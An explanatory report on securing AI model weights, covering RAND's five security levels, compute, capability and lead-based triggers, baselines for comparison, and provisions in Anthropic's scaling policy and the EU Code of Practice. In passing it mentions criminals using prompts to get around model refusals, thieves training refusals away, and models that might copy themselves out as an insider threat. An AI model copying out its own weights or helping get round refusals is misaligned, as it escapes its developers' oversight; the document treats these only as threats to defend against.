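# Tying Model-Weight Security to a Model's Lead over Existing and Open-Weight Models

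## Why model weights are protected and why protection might depend on other models

Model-weight security means preventing unauthorised people from copying the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers have always had a commercial reason to do this, since the numbers cost a great deal to produce. As models have become more useful for hacking and weapons work, governments and researchers have come to treat weight security as a public safety matter too. Strong protection is expensive and slows research, so someone has to decide which models deserve it. Some developers, regulators and researchers would base that decision on how a model compares with others, protecting it heavily while it is well ahead and relaxing the protection once anyone can download an equally good model.

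A language model uses a long chain of multiplications and additions to predict what comes next in a text. Numbers called weights set how strongly one step in the chain affects a later one. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights, which fit in a file. For the largest models of 2024, that file ran to terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024).

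Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, but may let the public use the model through a website or a paid service. Some closed models are internal, meaning the developer uses them but has not released them.

### What a thief gets that a customer does not

Customers of a closed model don't have access to its weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can log or block the exchange, close the account or withdraw the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can do none of this.

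Some safeguards, such as filters and usage monitoring, sit outside the weights, so they no longer apply once a thief runs the model elsewhere. Others, such as refusing to help with a weapon, are trained into the model, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away or add skills that the developer left out. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a further step, in which the thief distributes the model without its safeguards at scale. Thieves face none of the constraints that regulators, courts and customers would place on a company that did the same, a point that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes in its discussion of weight theft.

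Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

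Model weights are easier to protect than research ideas, partly because the file is so large. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) observes that research know-how can leave a company through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers. Weights are also a single digital object, and most people who use a model don't need to read the raw file, so a developer can tightly restrict access to it.

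Theft of model weights is permanent because a copy is as good as the original and is easy to copy again. The owner still has the file, so they may not notice the theft. If they do, they cannot recall the copies or confirm that the holders have deleted them. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of theft, as opposed to leaks, as of December 2025.

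That clean record is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Attackers at that level usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field use the scale from RAND's 2024 study to describe how well a developer guards its weights. The researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The researchers then listed 38 ways of getting at weights, including exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) is the protection a developer needs against one of these classes, and it includes every measure from the levels below.

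- SL1 should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who spray the same crude attack at thousands of targets.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, meaning skilled individuals and capable groups that are not putting much effort into this particular target.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and the developer's own disgruntled employees.
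- SL4 should stop most of the routine operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that such bodies can run more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND's definition asks only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper end of the scale is therefore based on informed guesses about attackers whose methods are secret.

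The leading companies are around the middle of the scale. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at SL3 or just below it. Anthropic disputed this, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had conceded much of the substance in its own risk report in August, which stated that its safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that bar.

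### What the higher levels cost

RAND put no dollar figure on any security level, but it found that cost and effort rise steeply from one to the next. This is because SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Opponents' budgets are another rough indication of the scale. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates of North Korea's spending run from $400 million to $800 million.

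Much of the burden of protecting weights is lost convenience and speed. RAND expects developers to give up considerably more productivity from SL4 upwards than at the lower levels. One SL4 measure is a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to transfer, giving the defender time to notice. The limit can also hinder legitimate work, though the experts disagreed about how much. They also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can reduce the trade-off between security and productivity by letting researchers work with a model through a narrow interface that never exposes the raw file.

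SL5 goes further by keeping the weights, except for copies in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Security also takes priority over keeping the service running, so if a critical system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that some of the work could take years, and that developers would probably need help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the study's first author, has since proposed a national programme to reach that level.

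Some of the work of protecting model weights looks feasible now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that a developer could build with proven technology to run finished models. It would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions narrow its use, and RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that changes its models every few weeks and serves millions of customers over the internet could not run its whole business from such a facility.

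### Three ways to decide when a model needs more protection

SL5 costs too much for every developer to apply it to every model, so a rule needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a model that obliges its developer to protect it more strongly. Three kinds of trigger are in use or under discussion.

The first is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its provider must then ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model, among other duties. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching the European threshold would take roughly a thousand of them running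 for a year. The United States had a similar rule, at 10^26 operations, which required developers to report how they secured their weights. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

Compute is easy to count and can be estimated before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute would. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter, but they argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

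A second trigger is measured dangerous capability. The developer tests whether a model can do something specific and harmful, and tightens security if it can. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed the company's "ASL-3" security standard. That standard covered threats from criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own staff and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, as the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show. Capability tests measure potential harm more directly than compute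 does, but they are harder to run and their results take more judgement to interpret.

The third kind of trigger compares a model with other models. A simple version might require SL4 for any model more than six months ahead of the best publicly downloadable one, and SL3 for the rest. Such rules are called frontier-relative triggers because they base requirements on a model's position relative to other models, whereas the first two kinds use a fixed threshold. Real policies tend to make this comparison less explicitly. In the passages that METR reproduces, Meta's framework sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which depends on what else is available.

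A fixed threshold, whether based on training compute or dangerous capability, keeps applying to a model until someone rewrites the rule. A model that took 10^25 operations to train will always have taken that many, and a model that can help a novice build a weapon does not lose the ability when a rival acquires it. Under a comparative threshold, the duty to protect the weights can lapse without any change to the model, because another company has published one as good. The developer also needs to know about other developers' models, which neither fixed threshold requires.

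### The intuition behind comparison

The protection a model's weights need may depend on which other models are available. RAND notes in passing that once a developer has made a model public "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". Similarly, if a company's closed model is no better than one anyone can download, a criminal who wants its abilities can get them without stealing its weights. Severe restrictions on the company's researchers would then seem to add very little safety, and the money spent on them might do more good elsewhere.

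The other half of the intuition is that someone who steals a model with no equal gains abilities they could not have bought or downloaded, and the developer's country may lose a lead that took years to build. Faisal's article mentions a current example. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. An adversary that obtained those discoveries, by theft or through its own research, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive data. As long as only a few companies can produce such discoveries, the models that produce them are an obvious target.

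Together, the two halves of the comparative argument suggest spending on security where a theft would change the most. But RAND's remark was about copies of a single public model, and the first half extends it to a different model that is about as capable.

Any comparative rule raises two questions. The first is whether stealing a model's weights does little or no harm when an equally capable model can already be downloaded. The second is how to measure the model's lead. Someone has to choose which existing models to compare it with, then express the lead either in points on a test or in the months that downloadable models need to catch up. Both steps are harder when the strongest models are internal ones that no outsider has tested.

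## Which existing models to compare with

A model can be ahead of one rival and behind another at the same time, so a rule that depends on a model's lead has to name the baseline, which is the model or set of models it is compared with. Researchers use the same word when they work out marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what its baseline already poses. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several possible baselines, including human performance, the models of an earlier year, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that companies have not settled on one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether a baseline should include current AI systems at all and, if so, whether a company's own systems count or only those of its competitors.

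### Five candidates

The easiest baseline is the largest training run to date, measured in arithmetic operations. It helps identify whose models deserve a closer look, but it is a poor guide to what a thief would gain, because the model trained with the most computing is often not the most capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, puts the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and took about an eighth as much computing by Epoch AI's estimate, but it scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

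OpenAI achieved this with GPT-5 by concentrating on post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training methods reduce the computing power needed in the main run to roughly a tenth for the same performance. Developers are also using more computing power when models answer questions, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists among the weaknesses of using total training compute as a measure.

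A second candidate is the best publicly usable model, whether people download it or reach it through a company's service. This is the natural baseline for measuring a commercial lead, which is usually short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index for about a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The baseline also suits decisions about whether to publish a model's weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would compare each release with existing tools and closed models, because a release adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply. The baseline is less suitable for theft, because a thief can use a stolen model more freely than customers can use a closed one.

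The best downloadable model, or open-weight baseline, avoids that mismatch because its users have the same freedom as a thief with stolen weights. It is also easy to test, since anyone can download it. One weakness is that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to the standard tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this and warns that the gap between open and closed models could be larger than the scores suggest.

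Some comparisons need the best model anywhere, including internal models that no outsider has used. A government that wants to know whether a theft would end its country's technological lead has to consider the models foreign laboratories keep private as well as those they have published. Nobody has complete information about all of these models.

All four of these baselines are the same for every attacker. The last candidate varies, because it is the best model a given attacker can already download, rent or train, or has already stolen.

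### What a thief would gain

A thief gains only the abilities that the stolen model adds to what they could already do. In principle, then, the right baseline for theft is the best option the thief already has, even if there are better models that the thief cannot use.

A rule that measures a model's lead against the best model anywhere can require too little security, because thieves may not have access to that best model. Suppose a criminal gang is trying to steal a company's internal model, and a rival company has a slightly better one under heavy guard. The target has no lead over the rival's model, so the rule would require little protection. But if the best model the gang can download is much weaker, stealing the target would still transform what the gang can do.

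The argument still holds in this case, though less precisely. The gang may already be using a closed model through a service, with false accounts and prompts that get around the refusals, so its real baseline would be somewhere between the best downloadable model and the best public one. The rival's guarded model would also count towards the baseline if someone stole it and passed it on. A developer would seldom know this had happened, because the most serious state intrusions rarely become public.

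States are a harder case. A state whose own laboratories have a model nearly as strong as the target gains less ability from the theft than the gang would, but how much less depends on more than the models' overall scores. Two models with equal average scores can differ widely in the one skill the thief wants, such as breaking encryption. Williams and colleagues point out that someone can also combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone.

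A state's access to chips also matters. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. A state short of chips may struggle to train a leading model, but it needs far fewer to run one. Stealing a model would let it get around its main bottleneck, even if its current model is only a little behind.

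A state that already has a strong model may gain little by stealing another, but it could then lose control of the copy or give it to an ally or a criminal group. Whoever ends up with the copy may have had nothing comparable, so the thief's small gain is a poor measure of the total harm.

The attackers who are hardest to stop include the states with the best models of their own, which have less to gain from stealing another. If every capable state had such a model, a developer could argue for stopping at RAND's SL3, which should keep out the criminals who have most to gain. But a state with skilled hackers and no strong model would be hard to stop and would also gain a lot from theft. North Korea is a plausible example because it spends heavily on cyber operations and has released no leading model.

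A developer can't list every attacker's options, but it can estimate the most and the least an attacker could gain by stealing its model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the best downloadable model, so an attacker who could make use of stolen weights already has at least that much. The lead over that model is roughly the most any attacker could gain in overall ability, though models with similar scores can differ in particular skills. The lead over the best model anywhere is the least they could gain. A developer that would rather overestimate the harm than underestimate it should use the open-weight baseline, which is also public.

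### Covering everyone near the top, or only the leader

Two rules can make the same comparison but cover quite different sets of models. A frontier-connected threshold applies to every model within a set distance of the largest training run. A lead-based trigger applies only to models ahead of the baseline, and requires more security the further ahead they are. If ten companies had equally large and equally good public models, a frontier-connected threshold would cover all ten, while a lead-based trigger with the best public model as its baseline would cover none.

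The case for frontier-connected thresholds is mostly administrative. Training runs keep growing, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers more models each year. The European and American rules left officials to update their fixed numbers. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that moves automatically because it is tied to the largest model's training compute or to a tenth of it. They would still let regulators adjust the threshold by hand as they learn which models are dangerous.

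Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models each approach would catch. They took 296 models released from 2017 to 2023 from Epoch AI's database of notable models and used them to simulate the years to 2028. The simulation had three steps:

- It projected the total computing power in use for AI, growing about 4.1-fold a year. This rate blends the 6.3-fold historical growth in training compute with an outside forecast of 3.4-fold, which Kumar and Manning gave three times the weight.
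- It assigned 40% of that total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest went to running models, experiments and other uses.
- It divided the training share among large and small models in roughly the proportions of earlier years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest had taken about 90% of it.

Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, such as the share of computing that goes to the single largest model. By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, with a median of 165. For 10^26 operations, the range is 45 to 148. A frontier-connected threshold that covers models at least a tenth the size of the largest run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to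 35.

The figure of 165 is a running total, while 15 counts only one year's new models, so comparing them directly overstates the difference. The medians imply roughly 48 new models above 10^25 operations in 2028, about three times as many as under the frontier-connected threshold. The difference in trend is more important. New models above the fixed threshold rise from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier hardly changes. A regulator with a fixed staff would find a steady number much easier to handle.

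The forecast is less certain than its steady medians suggest. Kumar and Manning checked the simulation against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. But they had fitted it to data that included those years, and the ranges were wide. For 2021, the median forecast was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest, and the true number was 19. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 11 such models for 2030, with 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning also leave open whether a frontier-connected threshold is the better rule, which depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of computing behind a model or from its position relative to others.

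Any frontier-connected threshold would have covered Grok 4, but a lead-based trigger with the best public model as its baseline would not have. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its training run was the largest known, yet it scored 146.9 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 147.5 of OpenAI's o3-pro, which had come out a month earlier. Grok 4 did lead the best downloadable model of the time, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that scored 142.0, by about five points. That lead was gone by late January 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 with about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute.

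GPT-5 shows the opposite error. At its release in August 2025 it scored 150.0, higher than every other public model, so a lead-based trigger would have covered it. A frontier-connected threshold set half an order of magnitude below the largest training run, or at about a third of that run's compute, would have missed it. A threshold set a full order of magnitude below would have narrowly covered it. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, though, and if GPT-5's true figure were a quarter lower, even the lower threshold would have missed it.

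Outsiders often can't be sure whether a model's training compute exceeds a given threshold. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 public models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out. Where companies have to report their training compute, a regulator can settle most of these cases, but a developer without access to those reports knows only its own total.

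### Measuring the lead

A lead-based trigger needs a number for the lead. The margin is the model's own score minus the baseline's score on the same test or index:

margin = own score − baseline score

The margin is positive if the model is ahead of the baseline and negative if the baseline has overtaken it. In an invented example, with numbers that would be realistic on Epoch AI's index, a company has an internal model that scores 160. The best public model from a rival scores 154, and the best downloadable model scores 146. Another rival has an internal model at 163, and a hostile state has one at 157.

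| Baseline (all figures invented) | Baseline score | Margin of the 160-point model |
|---|---|---|
| Best downloadable model | 146 | 14 |
| Best rival public model | 154 | 6 |
| The hostile state's own model | 157 | 3 |
| Best model anywhere | 163 | −3 |

The company is 14 points ahead or 3 points behind depending on which model it is compared with, and every row of the table is correct. For a criminal group that can only use models it can download, the relevant lead is 14 points. The hostile state would gain only 3 points of overall ability from stealing the weights, but the company cannot calculate that figure because it doesn't know the state's score.

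To convert a lead in points into a lead in months, the company also needs to know how fast the baseline is rising. If downloadable models gain 2 points a month, they will need seven months to make up 14 points. If a rule requires SL4 only for leads of more than six months, this model would need SL4 today. A month later, the downloadable models would have reached 148, the lead would be six months, and the model would no longer need SL4.

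The assumed rate of improvement matters as much as the choice of baseline. Epoch AI finds that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. If downloadable models improved at that rate, the same 14-point margin would amount to a lead of a year instead of seven months. The 6-point lead over the rival's public model must be converted into time separately, since closed models improve at their own rate.

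A small margin between models can also be due to measurement error. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 and the open-weight Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, both from mid-2026, but the 90% ranges around the two scores overlap slightly. If a company's security level changed at a margin of 5 or 6 points, measurement error would sometimes trigger the change.

Even an exact margin measures only ability, and the same difference in ability can make very different amounts of harm possible. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes a similar point about percentages, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A six-point difference might mean slightly tidier computer code, or it might make a model able to break into a power company unaided. A developer therefore needs separate margins for dangerous skills, such as hacking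 and weapons work, as well as one for general ability.

### Baselines that move and baselines that stay put

Each of the five candidate baselines rises when someone trains, publishes or steals a better model, which shrinks an existing model's margin over it. Other comparisons use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year. To judge whether a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) compares it with the tools of 2021.

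Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call a baseline "pre-AI" if it leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" if it includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' published safety policies and found that companies did not consistently say which type they were using. This matters because a claim such as "this model adds little risk" can be true against one baseline and badly wrong against the other.

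GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index. If the invented scores were on that index, the company's model would permanently lead the best model of 2023 by 34 points. But its 14-point lead over the best downloadable model would disappear in seven months, even though the company's model had not changed.

A moving baseline is right for estimating what a theft would add today, since a thief can use today's models. A fixed baseline shows how much more people can do with AI than they could before it existed. Researchers who test whether a model helps with weapons usually compare it with an internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same document accepts that comparing a model with others already available can help to isolate the effect of releasing it. It also warns that total risk could grow quickly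 if each release only had to match existing models, which is the main argument for keeping a fixed baseline as a check.

A weight-security rule that compares a model with the tools of 2021 works like a fixed capability threshold, because the baseline never changes. For the duty to protect the weights to lapse when other models catch up, the baseline must be updated as those models improve.

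## Company policies, rules and proposals that use the comparison

Developers and regulators already compare models when they decide how much protection a model needs. A few provisions call for more protection when a company's model is ahead. It is more common for a provision to allow less protection when a similar model is available or poorly protected. Some of these provisions cover weight security, and others cover only deployment safeguards, meaning the filters, refusals and monitoring that limit what customers can do with a model.

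### More protection for a model that is ahead

A proposal called differential security compares a company's models only with each other. If an internal model is riskier than the company's best public one, the company protects the internal model more strongly. For example, if the public model gives a novice little help with making a pathogen and its unreleased successor gives a great deal, the successor would need tighter security until the company released it or another equally risky model. The company can run the same tests on both models, so it doesn't have to guess what rivals have.

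Differential security would leave gaps if it were the only rule. The weights of a public model are usually secret too, so they also need protection. A company could avoid the extra security costs by releasing its internal model early. A company far behind its rivals would also have to add security for each riskier model it built, even if anyone could already download a more dangerous one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. That finding does not trigger extra security. The requirement covers risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

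The same policy, in version 3.4 of 8 July 2026, has a lead-based trigger that looks at rivals. It appears in Appendix A under the heading "Anthropic in the lead" and has two conditions:

- Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model or will do so imminently.
- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years of progress in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, it would have to grow about 81-fold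 in a year. Anthropic added in July that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, however large their contribution.

If both conditions hold, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The argument should follow the policy's industry-wide recommendations. For models past this threshold, those include weight security strong enough to keep even a team backed by a leading state from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects that to mean protection roughly in line with RAND's SL4. A lead would therefore make SL4 close to a requirement for continuing development and deployment.

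Even the choice of SL4 depends on other actors. Anthropic would base the required security level on the strongest plausible attacker that is not part of a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies and states within such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It is easier to end than to start, because starting it requires clear evidence about competitors, while a credible rumour about a rival's internal model might be enough to change Anthropic's belief. The policy also does not quantify "significant" or "soon". If "soon" meant six months, few past leaders would have qualified, since only GPT-4 has topped Epoch AI's index for that long since March 2023.

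Appendix A covers two other situations. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall protection and will delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't promise to delay.

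None of these commitments applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for. It is also when a company has the most reason to argue that its own precautions make little difference. Anthropic may still choose to pause, and it plans to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, whatever its competitors do.

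### The EU's exemption for models that trail a download

The EU's *Code of Practice* (10 July 2025) lets a developer drop a set of weight-security duties for some of its models. The Code is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Commitment 6 deals with theft, leaks and unauthorised access to models that pose systemic risk.

According to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the commitment requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to stop. These must include outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, as well as the company's own staff and models that might copy themselves out. Signatories must also keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt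 them in storage and transit, limit who can reach them, check the backgrounds of people with access and test the defences with mock attacks. They may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The Code's security requirements don't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with openly downloadable weights. The requirements don't increase gradually with a model's lead, so a model only slightly ahead of the best open-weight model needs the full set of protections.

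The exemption could cover recent flagship models. Epoch AI's index ranks the downloadable Kimi K3, from mid-2026, above GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If overall scores determine whether the exemption applies, the Code's weight-security duties for GPT-5 would have lasted about a year.

An exempt model still falls under the rest of the Code. Its provider must judge the model's systemic risks acceptable before going ahead, and the Code lists vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security as possible sources of such risk. If the weights are stolen in a serious breach, the provider must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. The AI Act's own requirement of adequate cybersecurity also still applies, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

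### Hard cases in the EU wording

Commitment 6 does not exempt an equal model, because "inferior" means worse. The same chapter has a different test for models that qualify for lighter safety duties because they resemble one already judged safe. Their test scores may be "lower than or equal to" the older model's, within a negligible margin of error. This difference suggests that the drafters deliberately left equality out of Commitment 6, or at least that a company can't easily read it in.

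Measurement error makes this line hard to apply, because a company whose model scores one point below a downloadable model can't be confident that its own is inferior. Under the rules for models that resemble a safe one, signatories must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for such uncertainty, but Commitment 6 sets no margin for its own comparison.

The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is weaker overall than a downloadable model but stronger in biology. If "capabilities" means general ability, the model is exempt. If it means each ability separately, the downloadable model would have to be better at everything that matters, so the exemption does not apply. Neither the exemption nor the glossary settles which reading is right. But under the Code's recital on interpretation, signatories read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic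 risks. That purpose favours keeping the protection, because a thief who steals the model gains help with biology that no downloadable model offers.

If each ability counts separately, a company can't combine several downloadable models to qualify for the exemption. The exemption requires "at least one model" that is superior, and the glossary limits comparisons under Commitment 6 to single model versions. One downloadable model with better hacking skills and another with better biology skills would not be enough, even though a thief could use both.

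Comparing single versions also makes the result depend on which version of its own model the company tests. A public version that refuses to discuss pathogens may score badly on a biology test, while an internal version without those refusals scores well. The public version might then look inferior to an open-weight model, although a thief could train the refusals away. Elsewhere in the chapter, signatories have to test a model with techniques that bring out its full abilities and at least match those a malicious user could manage. Applying the same standard here would solve the problem, but Commitment 6 does not expressly require it.

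The glossary also limits which downloadable models count. Unless the context requires otherwise, "model" in this chapter means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so a specialised protein-design program would not count. Some strong general models may not count either. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 could still qualify because of its abilities, since the compute figure only creates a presumption, but a company that wanted the exemption would have to argue that its rival's model poses systemic risk.

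Leaked weights fit the exemption's literal wording if anyone can download them, because it requires public availability but not the owner's consent. A leak from one company could release its competitors from protecting their weaker models. However, a competitor might have to download and run the stolen weights to prove that its own model was weaker. If criminals kept the weights to themselves or sold them privately, the exemption would not apply because the weights would not be publicly available.

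Signatories must protect a model until its weights "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted", but this wording doesn't require the developer to be the one who publishes them. Read literally, a company that failed to prevent a public leak would no longer have to protect the leaked model. This makes some sense, because guarding the remaining copies would achieve little. The company would still have to report the breach and keep protecting its other models.

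Withdrawn weights raise the opposite problem. The exemption depends on a download being available now, so competitors' duties should return if the publisher takes the files down and no public copy remains. In practice, other sites often keep copies, which would preserve the exemption. If only private copies remained, the duties would return even though thousands of people might still have the weights. The withdrawn model's own developer would not regain its duty to protect the model, because that duty ended on publication and the text has no provision for restoring it.

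A company that loses the exemption may have little security in place. When a signatory relies on a model's resemblance to a safe one and that comparison fails, it has six months to find another comparison or meet the full requirements. Commitment 6 has no such period, so a provider would be in breach from the day the last public copy of the comparison model disappeared until it met the security requirements.

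A similar problem arises during ordinary training. The commitment applies throughout a model's life, including development. A half-trained model may be exempt because it is inferior to a good downloadable model, but it may surpass that model a week later. Signatories may phase in protection as capabilities grow, but they have to plan for expected as well as current capabilities. A careful developer would put the security in place before training and ignore the early exemption.

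### Guidance and enforcement in the EU

On 28 October 2026 the Commission published a report that shows how it might resolve such questions. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital policy department, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the commitment's ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, as well as proportionality and whether a reading would make the rule effective. Applied to Commitment 6, the same method would probably exclude an equal model because of the commitment's ordinary meaning and protect the biology model because of the commitment's purpose. There appears to be no comparable guidance on Commitment 6 itself.

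For now, providers apply the exemption themselves. A company that claims lighter safety duties because its model resembles a safe one must justify that claim in its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The Future of Life Institute's copy has no equivalent requirement for a company that claims its model is inferior to one available for download. Providers must still describe the model's capabilities, record their key decisions on risk and give those records to the AI Office on request.

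The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that relies on the exemption would therefore be wise to record which download it used, which versions it compared and when.

The AI Act also makes a wider comparison by defining systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition affects every duty in the chapter. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who chaired the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They worried that the fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would soon capture hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or to enforce the duties only for risks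 at the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission did so, the weight-security rules could stop covering a model because more advanced models had appeared, even if no downloadable model had matched its capabilities.

### Companies that compare themselves with competitors

The Code's exemption uses downloadable models as its baseline, but several companies also consider their rivals' closed models. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research non-profit, examined the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

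The six policies use the comparison differently. Some let the company lower its protection, while others use existing models only to judge whether a new one is dangerous. The count also covers all safety measures, not just weight security, so it doesn't mean that six companies would weaken their weight security if a rival did.

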